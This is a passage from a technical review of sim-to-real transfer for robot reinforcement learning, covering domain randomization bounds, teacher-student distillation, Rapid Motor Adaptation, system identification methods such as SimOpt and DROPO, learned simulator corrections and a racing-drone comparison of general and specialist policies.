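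3. Regret is never negative, so the trained policy's regret in any one of the M worlds is at most MC.

When the worlds are distinguishable, the simpler policy tries the most informative actions, eliminates worlds that don't fit the results, and follows the specialist policy for the one that remains. If some worlds are too similar to tell apart this way, it uses an optimistic learning algorithm, which acts as if the real world were the most favourable one still consistent with the evidence. If the results are worse than they would be in that world, they help to rule it out.

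The factor of M appears because all the regret could fall in a single world. A policy trained to minimise its largest regret would avoid this factor, since its largest regret could not exceed the simpler policy's C.

All these upper limits depend on D being finite, which means that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a room that gives no reward. Neither room has an exit, and the worlds differ in which door leads to which room. Under any policy, the agent's expected loss is at least about H/2 in one of the worlds. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns which door was better only after it can no longer switch rooms. Chen and colleagues prove that without the assumption that D is finite, the regret of the average-optimal policy can grow in proportion to H. The assumption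 is reasonable for a robot arm that can return to its starting position, but less so for a walking robot that may break a leg.

### A teacher that sees more than the robot can

The theory assumes perfect training, but a network that has to learn both to walk and to infer its surroundings by trial and error may learn neither. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, encountered this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. A network that received the last 0.4 seconds of sensor readings failed to learn to balance when they trained it directly with reinforcement learning. The same network learned to walk when they trained it in two stages:

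1. Train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. Besides the usual sensor readings, give it the friction, the contact forces, any pushes on the robot and the height of the ground around each foot. An encoder network compresses this extra information into a short list of numbers.
2. Give a student policy only a history of readings that the real robot can provide. Let the student control the simulated robot, and record the teacher's action and encoding for each situation it reaches.
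3. Adjust the student to reduce the sum of two squared errors, (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's encoding − student's encoding)², then repeat the second step.

The student has to be in control while collecting data because its small errors lead to situations that the teacher would avoid, and it would not learn to recover from them without practice. After training, engineers discard the teacher and run only the student on the robot.

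The final version used 2 seconds of history. It walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation, although the simulator contained only rigid ground. It also controlled two robots during four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure.

Lee and colleagues also varied the length of the student's memory. It made little difference on even slopes, but students with longer memories could climb higher steps, particularly with the hind legs, which reach a step after the front legs have hit it. When the team pushed the simulated robot sideways for 5 seconds, a student with 2 seconds of memory drifted off course 35.5 per cent less than one with a single reading.

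In the lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Guanya Shi says that domain randomization is essentially robust control and learning to adapt is essentially adaptive control, and that engineers can use both at once. Lee and colleagues used both, randomizing friction and pushes while training the teacher. Shi also describes a one-stage alternative in which, as in M2TD3, only the value network receives the hidden parameters. The policy then learns from its own rewards instead of copying a teacher.

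### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, which trains a robot to walk and to identify its environment in separate stages. The first stage trains a base policy in simulation with access to 17 numbers describing the robot's load, the strength of its motors, the friction and the local terrain height. An encoder, trained together with the policy, compresses these to eight. In the second stage, an adaptation module learns to predict the eight numbers from the previous half second of states and actions. It can do this because the difference between the movement a robot commands and the movement it makes depends on its load and the ground.

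Like ANYmal's student, the module trains on data from a simulated robot acting on the module's own imperfect predictions. On the real robot, a 12-kilogram quadruped called the A1, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second while the base policy acts 100 times a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation. The test parameters ranged slightly beyond the training values and changed about once a second on average. Each row covers three training runs with 1,000 episodes per run.

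| Policy | Success | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with no information about the world | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Estimates the original parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Optimises the encoding using trials in the test world | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Expert, given the true encoding | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

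Adaptation closed about 80 per cent of the gap in success rate between the robust policy and the expert. However, when the team removed the adaptation module, the base policy did worse than the robust one. A policy that learns to rely on information about its world can therefore do worse without it than a policy that never had it.

Estimating the original parameters also did worse than the robust policy. Kumar and colleagues argue that identifying the parameters exactly is difficult and unnecessary, since different combinations can have the same effect on the robot's movement. The adaptation module only has to estimate what would change the robot's actions. The method that ran trials in the test world took 40,000 samples, which was too slow for parameters that changed every second. This test therefore doesn't show how well the method would do if the parameters stayed fixed.

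On the real A1, the adaptive policy crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In one run that the team analysed, the estimated encoding shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted after its gait recovered, as it should if the floor was still slippery. The robot could also carry 12 kilograms, its own weight. Without the adaptation module, it usually stopped moving at loads above 8 kilograms, though it rarely fell. These indoor tests had only five trials per method.

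### When the teacher sets a bad example

A teacher that is given the hidden information never needs to look for it. Suppose a robot must lift a box that needs a force of either 4 or 10 newtons, with equal probability. The teacher is given the weight and applies the right force, so a student that imitates it never sees it nudge the box to test the weight. Before the student has any evidence about the weight, it minimizes its expected squared error by applying the average force of 7 newtons, which is wrong for both boxes.

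*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a grid world. The teacher sees all eight neighboring cells and walks to the goal without turning. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn often to avoid obstacles, but the teacher's fastest route contains no turns to copy. *RAIL* (2026) also treats direct imitation as insufficient when the student sees less than an unconstrained teacher. According to *TAME-Nav* (2026), teacher-student training is widespread in legged locomotion, but recent studies have found that teachers can rely too heavily on information the student lacks, so engineers need to consider the student's limits while training the teacher.

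Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, calculate how much imitation can lose. Consider a student that works out the probability of each hidden state from its history, draws a state at random from those probabilities, and does what the teacher would do there. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, then

teacher's return − student's return ≤ 2 × Σ E[1 − probability of the likeliest state],

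where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. If the student's history makes one state 99 per cent certain at each of ten steps, it loses at most 0.2.

Random dynamics keep creating uncertainty about the state that the student may never resolve. In three simulated walking and running tasks, Song and colleagues found that imitation became less competitive with direct reinforcement learning as motor noise increased. Training the teacher with motor noise could improve the student, even when the target environment had no such noise. This is probably because the noise makes the teacher's actions vary more smoothly from one state to the next, so confusing two similar states does less harm.

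Engineers can also let the student behave differently from its teacher. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) describes a student that infers the hidden information from 100 past observations. After the imitation stage, the team trained the entire student further with reinforcement learning, which can reward useful behavior that the teacher never showed.

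### Estimating the hidden parameters explicitly

Kumar and colleagues found exact estimates unhelpful, but Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025) had more success with them in *PrivilegedDreamer*. They extended DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world and trains its policy on episodes generated by that model. DreamerV2 already has memory, but they added a separate recurrent network that estimates the hidden parameters from past states and actions. The simulator supplies the true values during training. The estimates go into the world model, the policy and the value network.

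The table gives average rewards on five simulated tasks after 2 million training steps. SAC, introduced earlier, has no memory and is included for comparison.

| Task and hidden parameter | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, friction | 766 | 716 | 475 |
| Swinging up a pendulum, mass | 563 | 289 | 455 |
| Throwing a ball, mass | 789 | 706 | 946 |
| Sorting objects, mass | 555 | 168 | 75 |
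| Moving a point to a target, motor strength | 670 | 488 | 393 |

The largest gain came in sorting, where a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. The hidden mass determines the goal in this task as well as how to reach it. Byrd and colleagues also tested Rapid Motor Adaptation, which scored only 82 on sorting, but they suspect it had too little training. Kumar and colleagues had trained their base policy for 1.2 billion steps, 600 times as many as Byrd and colleagues used.

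The two results on exact estimation are compatible. In the tasks used by Byrd and colleagues, which each have one or two hidden numbers with a distinct effect on movement, the estimates usually came close to the true values within a few steps. The A1's policy depended on 17 hidden numbers, some of which are hard to tell apart.

SAC did best at throwing. Byrd and colleagues suggest this is because the policy has only a few steps to estimate the ball's mass before releasing it, and small errors in a learned model accumulate over the ball's flight. All these results come from simulation with three training runs per method, and the pendulum scores varied greatly between runs.

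### Remembering the last fall

A policy may be able to detect a slippery floor with half a second of memory, but it needs a longer memory to learn to walk in an unfamiliar body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. Its memory can span up to about 18 seconds and continues after a fall. Training maximizes the total reward over an episode, which can contain several attempts with the same robot, so an early fall reduces the total less if it leads to better walking later.

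Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulations of ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the average progress toward a random goal, from 0 to 1. The last column shows TRON1, a two-legged robot with no ankle joints, which was the hardest case for LocoFormer without practice.

| Policy | All ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
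| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Short memory, but given the robot's geometry | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The short-memory policy remembers 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds. It did worse than LocoFormer even though it received the robot's geometry, which LocoFormer had to infer. The recurrent network came last, although it trained in the same setting as LocoFormer and its memory has no fixed time limit. Storing a long history is useful only if the network can learn during training what to keep.

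In one hardware demonstration, a robot walking on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. In another, a four-legged robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then began to walk by swinging its thighs widely. These are individual demonstrations without success rates. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist, so it makes sense for someone with thousands of different robots but not for someone with a single robot model.

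### When memory fails, and when learning is dangerous

Longer histories give a network more information, but also more irrelevant detail to learn from. When Kumar and colleagues fed the recent history directly into a single policy network instead of using a separate adaptation module, the policy produced unnatural gaits and performed poorly in simulation. History made little difference to ANYmal on slopes and did not help in a racing drone test described in the section on specialists.

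Fujinami and colleagues show that the form of the memory matters even in simple linear systems. In one variant of their opening example, a is 2 or −2. A controller that combines the five latest values of x reached an average cost of 5.1, while a more flexible type of controller with an internal state got down to only 21.8 because it was harder to train. The team therefore starts with a controller that has no memory and adds longer memory only when training stalls. For ten simulated pendulums of different masses and lengths, the cost fell substantially only once the controller used the five latest readings.

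Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the best controller for a given memory length, provided the sampled systems are similar enough. The proof permits less variation among the systems as the memory gets longer, even though longer memory is useful because it lets the controller handle more variation. They regard this mismatch as an open problem.

For some sets of worlds, no single linear controller works in every world, however much memory it has. If the next value of x is x + bu, where u is the agent's push and b is either 1.1 or −1.1, the same push moves x in opposite directions in the two worlds. An agent could push once, see which way x moves and correct it from then on, but that rule is not linear. With random disturbances, the agent might need several pushes to be sure which world it is in, and some of them would move x the wrong way.

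Such tests can be dangerous for a physical machine. Kumar and colleagues note that an earlier method needed 4 to 8 minutes of real walking data to adapt, and that even 3 to 5 minutes may be impractical on rocky ground, where an untrained robot would keep falling and damage itself. Their method avoids separate experiments by learning from ordinary steps in less than a second, but the robot must still survive those steps before the estimate is useful. A small robot can usually survive a first fall like LocoFormer's, but a robot at the edge of a staircase may need a policy that is cautious from the first step and takes more risk only as it learns.

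## Measuring the real system and randomizing less

Engineers can make a robot's first steps less risky by measuring the robot beforehand. Advocates of measurement also argue that unnecessary randomization is harmful, because each extra variation makes the task harder to learn and the resulting behavior more cautious.

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. They varied only the cabinet's sideways position and gave the policy the handle's position. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the policy learned to open the drawer. As they raised it to 10 centimetres, the policies still reached for the handle but no longer opened the drawer. Every policy trained for 200 rounds, so longer training might have helped.

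### Estimating masses, delays and motors

System identification means estimating a system's parameters from its recorded motion. To find the mass of a trolley, for example, an engineer can push it with a known force and measure the acceleration. If three pushes of 10 newtons produce accelerations of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second squared, the mass is about 5 kilograms. To find a motor's delay, the engineer can replay recorded commands in a simulator with delays of 0, 1, 2 milliseconds and so on, and keep the delay that reproduces the recorded motion best. With several unknowns, the engineer looks for the combination that minimises

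Σ (recorded next state − simulated next state)²,

summed over the recorded steps.

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, did this for a pendulum of unknown mass and length. They applied random torques, recorded the angular velocity with some noise, and tried all 3,721 combinations of 61 masses and 61 lengths. The torques were needed to identify the mass, because a frictionless pendulum swinging freely moves the same way whatever its mass.

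Some parts of a robot are too complicated to describe with a few parameters. A motor's torque depends on its mechanics and its control software, and Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, considered the torque nearly impossible to model accurately by hand. They recorded commands and the resulting torques on the four-legged ANYmal and trained a neural network to predict the torques from the commands. In the simulator, this "actuator net" supplied the torque at each of the robot's 12 joints, and rigid-body physics computed the motion. Policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot, and one beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 per cent.

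Hwangbo and colleagues still used some randomness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists stochastic modelling of the robot's rigid parts as the first step of their method. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out two practical limits of the approach: training an actuator model usually requires accurate torque sensors, and a model of the motors alone often fails when something changes in the robot as a whole.

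### A walking robot that transferred without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether a walking robot needs to be trained with randomized physics. They used the Laikago, a four-legged robot to which an earlier team had failed to transfer similar gaits directly. Their policies learned to follow rough sketches of a trot, in which diagonal legs swing together, and a pace, in which legs on the same side swing together. Masses, motor settings and delays stayed fixed throughout training.

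Both gaits worked on the real robot without further training. Xie and colleagues then made conditions steadily worse to find the most extreme in which the robot could balance for more than 10 seconds. The simulated figures are averages over three policies, but the team tested only one policy per gait on the robot to avoid damaging it.

| Limit of balance | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
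|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

These margins were much larger than the likely errors in the simulator. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the real delay is usually below 4 milliseconds.

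Xie and colleagues traced the earlier failure to policies that received no estimate of the body's velocity and motors that corrected position errors very stiffly. When they removed the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. When they made the motors four times as stiff, the trotting robot sometimes kicked its feet backward because the feet had not touched the ground at the expected time. A soft motor lags behind its target position, so the policy in effect controls force, which makes an early or late footfall less disruptive. Randomizing mass, inertia, stiffness and delay did not make either design work.

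Randomization also had drawbacks. With the good design, it lowered the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the hardware. Without the velocity estimate, it raised the delay that pacing policies could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds but halved the mass they could carry, from 18 to 9 kilograms. The extra tolerance for delay was useless on this robot, whose delay is under 4 milliseconds, but it would matter on a robot with a longer delay. Randomization did provide that tolerance, as its advocates promise. A policy trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and no other variation, coped with 32.

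The study therefore supports choosing carefully what to randomize, but doesn't show that walking robots generally can do without randomization. Xie and colleagues tested moderate gaits on one robot and expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping. They note that ANYmal needed a model of its motors and that another robot, the Minitaur, needed randomized delays. They also chose the motor stiffness by experiment, so engineering effort did some of what randomization might have done.

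### Fitting the range to the robot's own behavior

Measurement doesn't have to produce a single number for each parameter. Engineers can instead use real data to decide where the randomization range should lie and how wide it should be. SimOpt, the method of Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between training and measuring:

1. Start with a fairly narrow bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters, and train a policy on it.
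2. Run the policy a few times on the real robot and record what the sensors can observe.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated recording is from the real one.
4. Move the distribution toward the worlds that match best.
5. Train the policy on the new distribution, and repeat.

In symbols, step 4 looks for the distribution ν_new that minimises

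E[D(simulated run in ξ, real run)], with ξ drawn from ν_new,

where D measures the difference between two recordings. The Kullback–Leibler distance between the new and old distributions must stay below a limit, because the policy has trained only on the old one and may behave erratically far from it.

In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg hanging from a soft rope into a hole. The arm missed at first, but after two rounds of three real runs each, the retrained policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. On the real drawer, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials after one round. Each round of the peg task also used 28,800 simulated runs to update the distribution, on a cluster of 64 graphics cards. Chebotar and colleagues compared SimOpt with wide fixed ranges only in simulation, so the hardware results show that the updates helped, but not how well a policy trained on wide ranges would have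 done.

SimOpt requires the real robot to run policies that may not work yet. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, avoid this by using recordings made in advance. A person can guide the robot by hand, or the robot can run an older policy that is known to be safe. The recordings don't have to show the final task, but they must show the relevant physics, since nobody can infer the friction of an object that never moves. The algorithm then works as follows:

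1. Draw a number of parameter settings from a candidate distribution.
2. For each recorded state, put the simulator in that state under each setting, apply the recorded action and note the next state.
3. Summarise these simulated next states by their mean m and variance, and add a small amount ε to the variance to allow for sensor noise. Call the total v.
4. Score the real next state s by its log-likelihood, which for a single measured quantity is −½[log v + (s − m)²/v], leaving out a constant.
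5. Adjust the center and width of the distribution to raise the total score, and repeat.

The score falls if the simulated states miss the real one or are spread out more than necessary. Suppose three identical pushes move a block 9, 10 and 11 centimetres. No single friction value reproduces all three distances, and the best score comes from a mean of 10 and a total variance of 0.67. If ε is zero, DROPO attributes all of that variance to friction, and randomizes it enough to give the simulated distances a standard deviation of about 0.8 centimetres. If ε is 0.67 or more, DROPO attributes all of the variance to the sensors and returns one friction value, as ordinary system identification would. Because ε partly determines the width of the range, Tiboni and colleagues suggest raising it until the error between real and simulated motion stops falling noticeably.

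DROPO's policies outperformed those of earlier methods in two tasks on real robots. But DROPO needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state. This is impossible for the peg on a rope, because the cameras can't measure how the rope is bent at each moment. SimOpt needs only the starting position and runs the policy from there.

### When the fitted range converges

In *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse methods like DROPO. They prove that as data grows, the center of the fitted distribution approaches the real parameters and its width shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, fitting a range therefore becomes the same as estimating the parameters.

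The proof assumes that some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, and that no other setting or mixture of settings would produce the same transition probabilities. It also assumes that transition probabilities change continuously with the parameters, and that the candidate distributions give every recorded transition a reasonable probability. If the recordings cover too few situations to identify a single distribution, the fitted distribution approaches the set of distributions that explain them equally well. For the freely swinging pendulum, every mass would explain the recordings equally well.

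Fickinger and colleagues then compare fitted ranges with uniform randomization over M possible worlds. They extend Chen and colleagues' argument, which bounds the average-optimal policy's regret by MC, where C is a simpler policy's largest regret in any world. The factor M comes from giving each world a probability of 1/M. For a world with probability α, the bound is C/α, so if the data raise the real world's probability to one half, the bound falls to 2C. The table shows how the bounds grow for a fixed α, omitting factors that don't depend on M or the episode length H.

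| Worlds | Uniform range | Fitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | M³ log(MH) | M² log(MH) |
| Any | √(M³H log(MH)) | √(MH log(MH)) |

The improvement is a factor of M in both rows, but it depends on the fit. If there are 100 worlds and misleading data reduce the probability of the real world to 0.1 per cent, the limit becomes 1,000C, ten times worse than with a uniform range. The theorem guarantees that enough data will prevent this, but it doesn't specify how many recordings are enough. The comparison is between upper limits, and actual losses may be far below both.

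A second result covers the case where no simulator setting reproduces reality. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real transition probabilities and those of the fitted mixture. The policy's regret in reality is at most its regret in the fitted mixture plus 2H²Δ. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 1 per cent makes the second term 200, although the total reward can't exceed 100. In this example the bound is informative only for errors below half a per cent, so it is of little use to engineers whose simulator lacks an important effect.

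With limited data, the fitted width can also shrink while the center is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues add an entropy reward to DROPO to counteract this. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the change reduced the error of the estimates from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 recordings, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. Nearly all of the error came from one mass of 167 kilograms, and the new method's error was higher with 40 recordings than with 20, so these figures are weak evidence of a general improvement.

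### How to spend a small measurement budget

An engineer who can make only a few real runs has to decide how far to trust the resulting parameter estimates. Rizvi and Tomar studied this problem with their pendulum, using a second simulator with hidden parameters in place of a real machine. The true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, and the initial guess was 1.0 for both. They varied the number of measured runs from 0 to 50 and the randomization range from zero to 50 per cent either side of the estimate. They trained ten policies for each combination. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

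| Measured runs | Training range | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Guess ± 50% | −764 |
| 0 | All plausible values, 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Ten runs closed nearly all of the gap. Once the team had any measurements, training at the estimate alone always produced the best policy. This approach is called certainty equivalence, and the section on average-case and worst-case training covers its theory. Randomizing by 20 per cent around the estimate lowered the return by 18 to 35 points, and randomizing by 50 per cent lowered it by 165 to 198. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 contained the true values, but a policy trained on all of it did no better than one trained on the wrong guess.

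The estimates themselves remained rough. Their average distance from the true values fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 runs, partly because the sensor noise biased the fit. Presumably some errors in mass and length cancel out in the pendulum's motion. Chebotar and colleagues saw something similar in their robot arm, where extra damping could make up for joints that were too compliant.

Rizvi and Tomar chose favourable conditions for measurement. Only two numbers were unknown, and they fitted the data with the same equations that generated it. Policies trained on wide ranges may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps that every policy received, and the team did not try a policy with memory. A wide range helped significantly when the initial guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available. Noisier sensors also increased the number of runs needed, to about 50.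 The advice to measure first is therefore well supported for parameters that a simulator contains. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful for effects the simulator lacks, such as slack in the gears. They cite Valassakis and colleagues, who found that simply adding random forces in training was competitive with adapting online when the simulator was structurally wrong.

### Correcting the simulator after deployment

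If no setting of the simulator fits, engineers can add a learned correction to it. *ASAP* (2025) does this for humanoid robots. The team records the real robot's movements and replays the same actions in simulation, where the motion drifts away from the recording. A second network then learns by reinforcement learning to add a correction to each action so that the simulated body stays close to the recorded one. The corrected simulator computes

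next state = f(state, action + correction),

where f is the original physics. If a real motor delivers only 90 per cent of the commanded movement, for instance, the network should learn to reduce simulated commands by a tenth. A policy trained in the corrected simulator will then learn to ask for more. The reward includes a penalty for large corrections, which discourages the network from changing more than it needs to.

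Dai and colleagues replace the physics altogether. They worked with TRON1, the two-legged robot without ankles from the LocoFormer tests, and wanted it to walk with a 15-kilogram load, about 80 per cent of its own weight, or on an oily floor. Their method has four stages:

1. Train a walking policy in an ordinary simulator with moderate randomization. At the same time, train a network to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions.
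2. Run 20 different policies on the robot under the new conditions, for about 30 minutes in total.
3. Train the prediction network further on these recordings.
4. Train the policy further inside the network, with a penalty where the network's several predictions disagree.

The variety of policies in the second stage matters because a learned model can be wrong about behavior it has no data on. A model trained on recordings of one policy predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the physics simulator. In a simulated test with 40,000 recorded steps, the normalized return was 0.15 when the recordings came from one policy and 0.90 when they came from 320. The model's errors also accumulate over time. Training the policy in imagined episodes of 20 seconds instead of 2 reduced its success rate on the slippery floor from 94 to 13 percent.

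The team compared five methods in a second simulator that stood in for reality, with three training runs each.

| Method | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range, excluding both conditions | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range, including both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, wide range | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics | 97% | 99% |

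The policies trained on the wide range scored zero because they stayed stable by crouching until the robot walked on its knees. Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking, so they counted this as failure. It is an extreme case of the overly cautious behavior that critics of randomization describe. But Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained on the same wide range, did well on the slippery floor without any recordings from it, so much of the problem was that the failed policies had no memory.

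With the load, system identification did almost as well as the learned model, but it failed completely on the slippery floor, where it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. The learned model produced a good policy from the same recordings, so the fitting procedure failed to extract information they contained. An engineer who trusted that estimate would have done worse than one who kept the original narrow range.

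On the real TRON1, the original policy failed all five trials in each condition. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oily surface. Dai and colleagues did not run the other methods on the robot. In Singh's audit, described in the introduction, better predictions often came with worse walking, which is another reason to test a learned simulator by the policies it produces.

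### The cost of measuring every machine

Supporters of randomization reply that a measurement describes one machine on one day. Bearings wear, a battery delivers less voltage as it drains, and a delivery robot's load changes with every parcel. If each new condition took 30 minutes of recording, as it did for TRON1, ten robots with three loads on two kinds of floor would need 30 hours. Someone would have to supervise the recording, and a robot that can't yet walk under the new conditions may fall during it. Randomization requires no robot time, and a single policy trained with it can serve a whole fleet, as Figure's does.

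A careful fit can also go out of date quickly, as the hand-tuned ranges for OpenAI's robot hand did when the hardware changed. A policy trained on a single estimate is even less able to handle such changes, although the Laikago's margins suggest that a well-designed controller can tolerate a good deal of error without randomization.

How much to measure therefore depends on how long the measurement stays valid. A robot's leg length hardly changes, so engineers can measure it once and stop varying it. The load may change several times a day, so it makes more sense to train on the loads the robot is likely to carry and let a policy with memory identify the current one. Joint friction changes over months, slowly enough that engineers could re-estimate it at each maintenance visit and randomize over the wear they expect before the next one.

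## How much a broadly trained policy loses to a specialist

Measuring every machine is worth less if a single broad policy does nearly as well on each of them as a policy trained for that machine alone. To find out, an engineer can train both and run them in the same world w:

loss in w = R(specialist for w, P_w) − R(broad policy, P_w).

The loss is the broad policy's regret, measured against a trained specialist instead of the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a real robot. If the specialist was trained badly, the measured loss is too small and can even be negative.

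How much a broadly trained policy loses to a specialist depends on where they are tested. The comparison favours the specialist most in simulation, where it runs in exactly the world it trained in. On a real machine, both policies face a world they have never trained in, so the specialist may lose its lead. The specialist also performs worse in every other world, so a comparison that leaves those worlds out misses the benefit of broad training.

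### One network for two racing drones

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, made all these comparisons with two racing quadcopter drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The 3-inch drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the 5-inch drone. Its motors spin about 50 per cent faster but have less than half the effect on its pitch.

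Each flight lasted up to 12 seconds on a figure-eight course with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. At each of 100 steps per second, the policy earned

reward = distance gained toward the center of the next gate − 0.001 × rotation rate.

A drone lost 10 points if it hit the ground or left the flight area. Either of these ended the flight, as did missing a gate. The small rotation penalty adds up over a flight, and a drone that turned at 10 radians per second throughout would lose 12 points.

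Every policy used the same network, with three layers of 64 neurons, about 10,000 weights and no memory. It turned the drone's position, speed, orientation and propeller speeds, and the location of the gates, into commands for the four motors. Each policy trained with PPO for 100 million steps, so only the simulated drones differed. For the general policy, Ferede and colleagues drew parameters from ranges meant to include both drones, such as a maximum propeller speed of 3,000 to 5,000 radians per second. For the specialists, they estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights and either kept them fixed or varied each one by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated flights.

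| Policy | 3-inch score | Gates | Crashes | 5-inch score | Gates | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 64.7 | 40 | 5.4% | 76.8 | 52 | 1.2% |
| 3-inch specialist, 0% | 78.6 | 46 | 0.6% | −1.8 | 2 | 100% |
| 3-inch specialist, 10% | 77.6 | 46 | 0.3% | −2.2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3-inch specialist, 20% | 69.0 | 43 | 0% | −6.2 | 3 | 100% |
| 3-inch specialist, 30% | 60.0 | 41 | 0% | 4.0 | 4 | 99.8% |
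| 5-inch specialist, 0% | −0.7 | 1 | 100% | 99.4 | 59 | 2.0% |
| 5-inch specialist, 10% | 4.6 | 4 | 100% | 92.8 | 55 | 1.5% |
| 5-inch specialist, 20% | −0.4 | 1 | 100% | 88.3 | 58 | 0.3% |
| 5-inch specialist, 30% | 4.2 | 3 | 100% | 74.0 | 49 | 0.1% |

The general policy scored 18 per cent less than the unrandomized specialist on the 3-inch drone and 23 per cent less on the 5-inch one. Each specialist crashed in almost every flight on the other drone. Even training them with 30 per cent variation didn't help, because the two drones differ by more than that.

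When the drone is unknown, the unrandomized 3-inch specialist has a higher expected score than the general policy only if the drone has at least an 85 per cent chance of being the 3-inch one. For the 5-inch specialist, the figure is 74 per cent. In practice, an owner can tell the drones apart and load the right specialist, so the general policy is more useful for drones that nobody has measured.

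The general policy also outscored the 30 per cent specialists on both drones, although it was trained on much wider ranges. This is likely because the specialists' training varied each motor independently, so the four could be badly mismatched. The general policy's training varied the motors' overall effect on roll and pitch by a factor of four but kept the motors similar to one another. A drone that is evenly weak is probably easier to fly than one that pulls to one side. The difficulty of a range therefore depends on which properties vary as well as how widely they vary.

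According to the published figures, the 3-inch drone is slightly outside the general range. Its motors' effects on roll vary from 479 to 650, a spread of 171, but the maximum spread in the general range is 100. This may have contributed to the general policy's higher crash rate on that drone.

### Real flights

Ferede and colleagues then flew each policy three times on the real drone it was meant for, beginning with a full battery and ending with a nearly empty one. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the flights tested control, not vision. The scores below are averages of the three flights.

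| Policy | 3-inch score | Gates | 5-inch score | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 49.3 | 31 | 61.1 | 46 |
| Specialist, 30% | 53.6 | 37 | 62.9 | 41–42 |
| Specialist, 20% | 55.6 | 35–36 | 71.3 | 48–49 |
| Specialist, 10% | 59.7 | 38–39 | 72.2 | 46–47 |
| Specialist, 0% | 8.1 | 5–7 | 13.0 | 8–13 |

The unrandomized specialists scored highest in simulation, but in reality they scored only 7 to 17 and soon stopped passing through the gates. The general policy beat them by 41 points on the 3-inch drone and 48 on the 5-inch one. The specialists trained with 10 per cent variation did best, and the general policy scored 17 and 15 per cent lower than they did. For an engineer who has measured a drone, these results favor randomizing a little around the measurements over using the general policy.

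Battery drain had little effect across the three flights in each row. These flights don't measure how much the results would change if the team retrained each policy, so differences of two or three points mean little.

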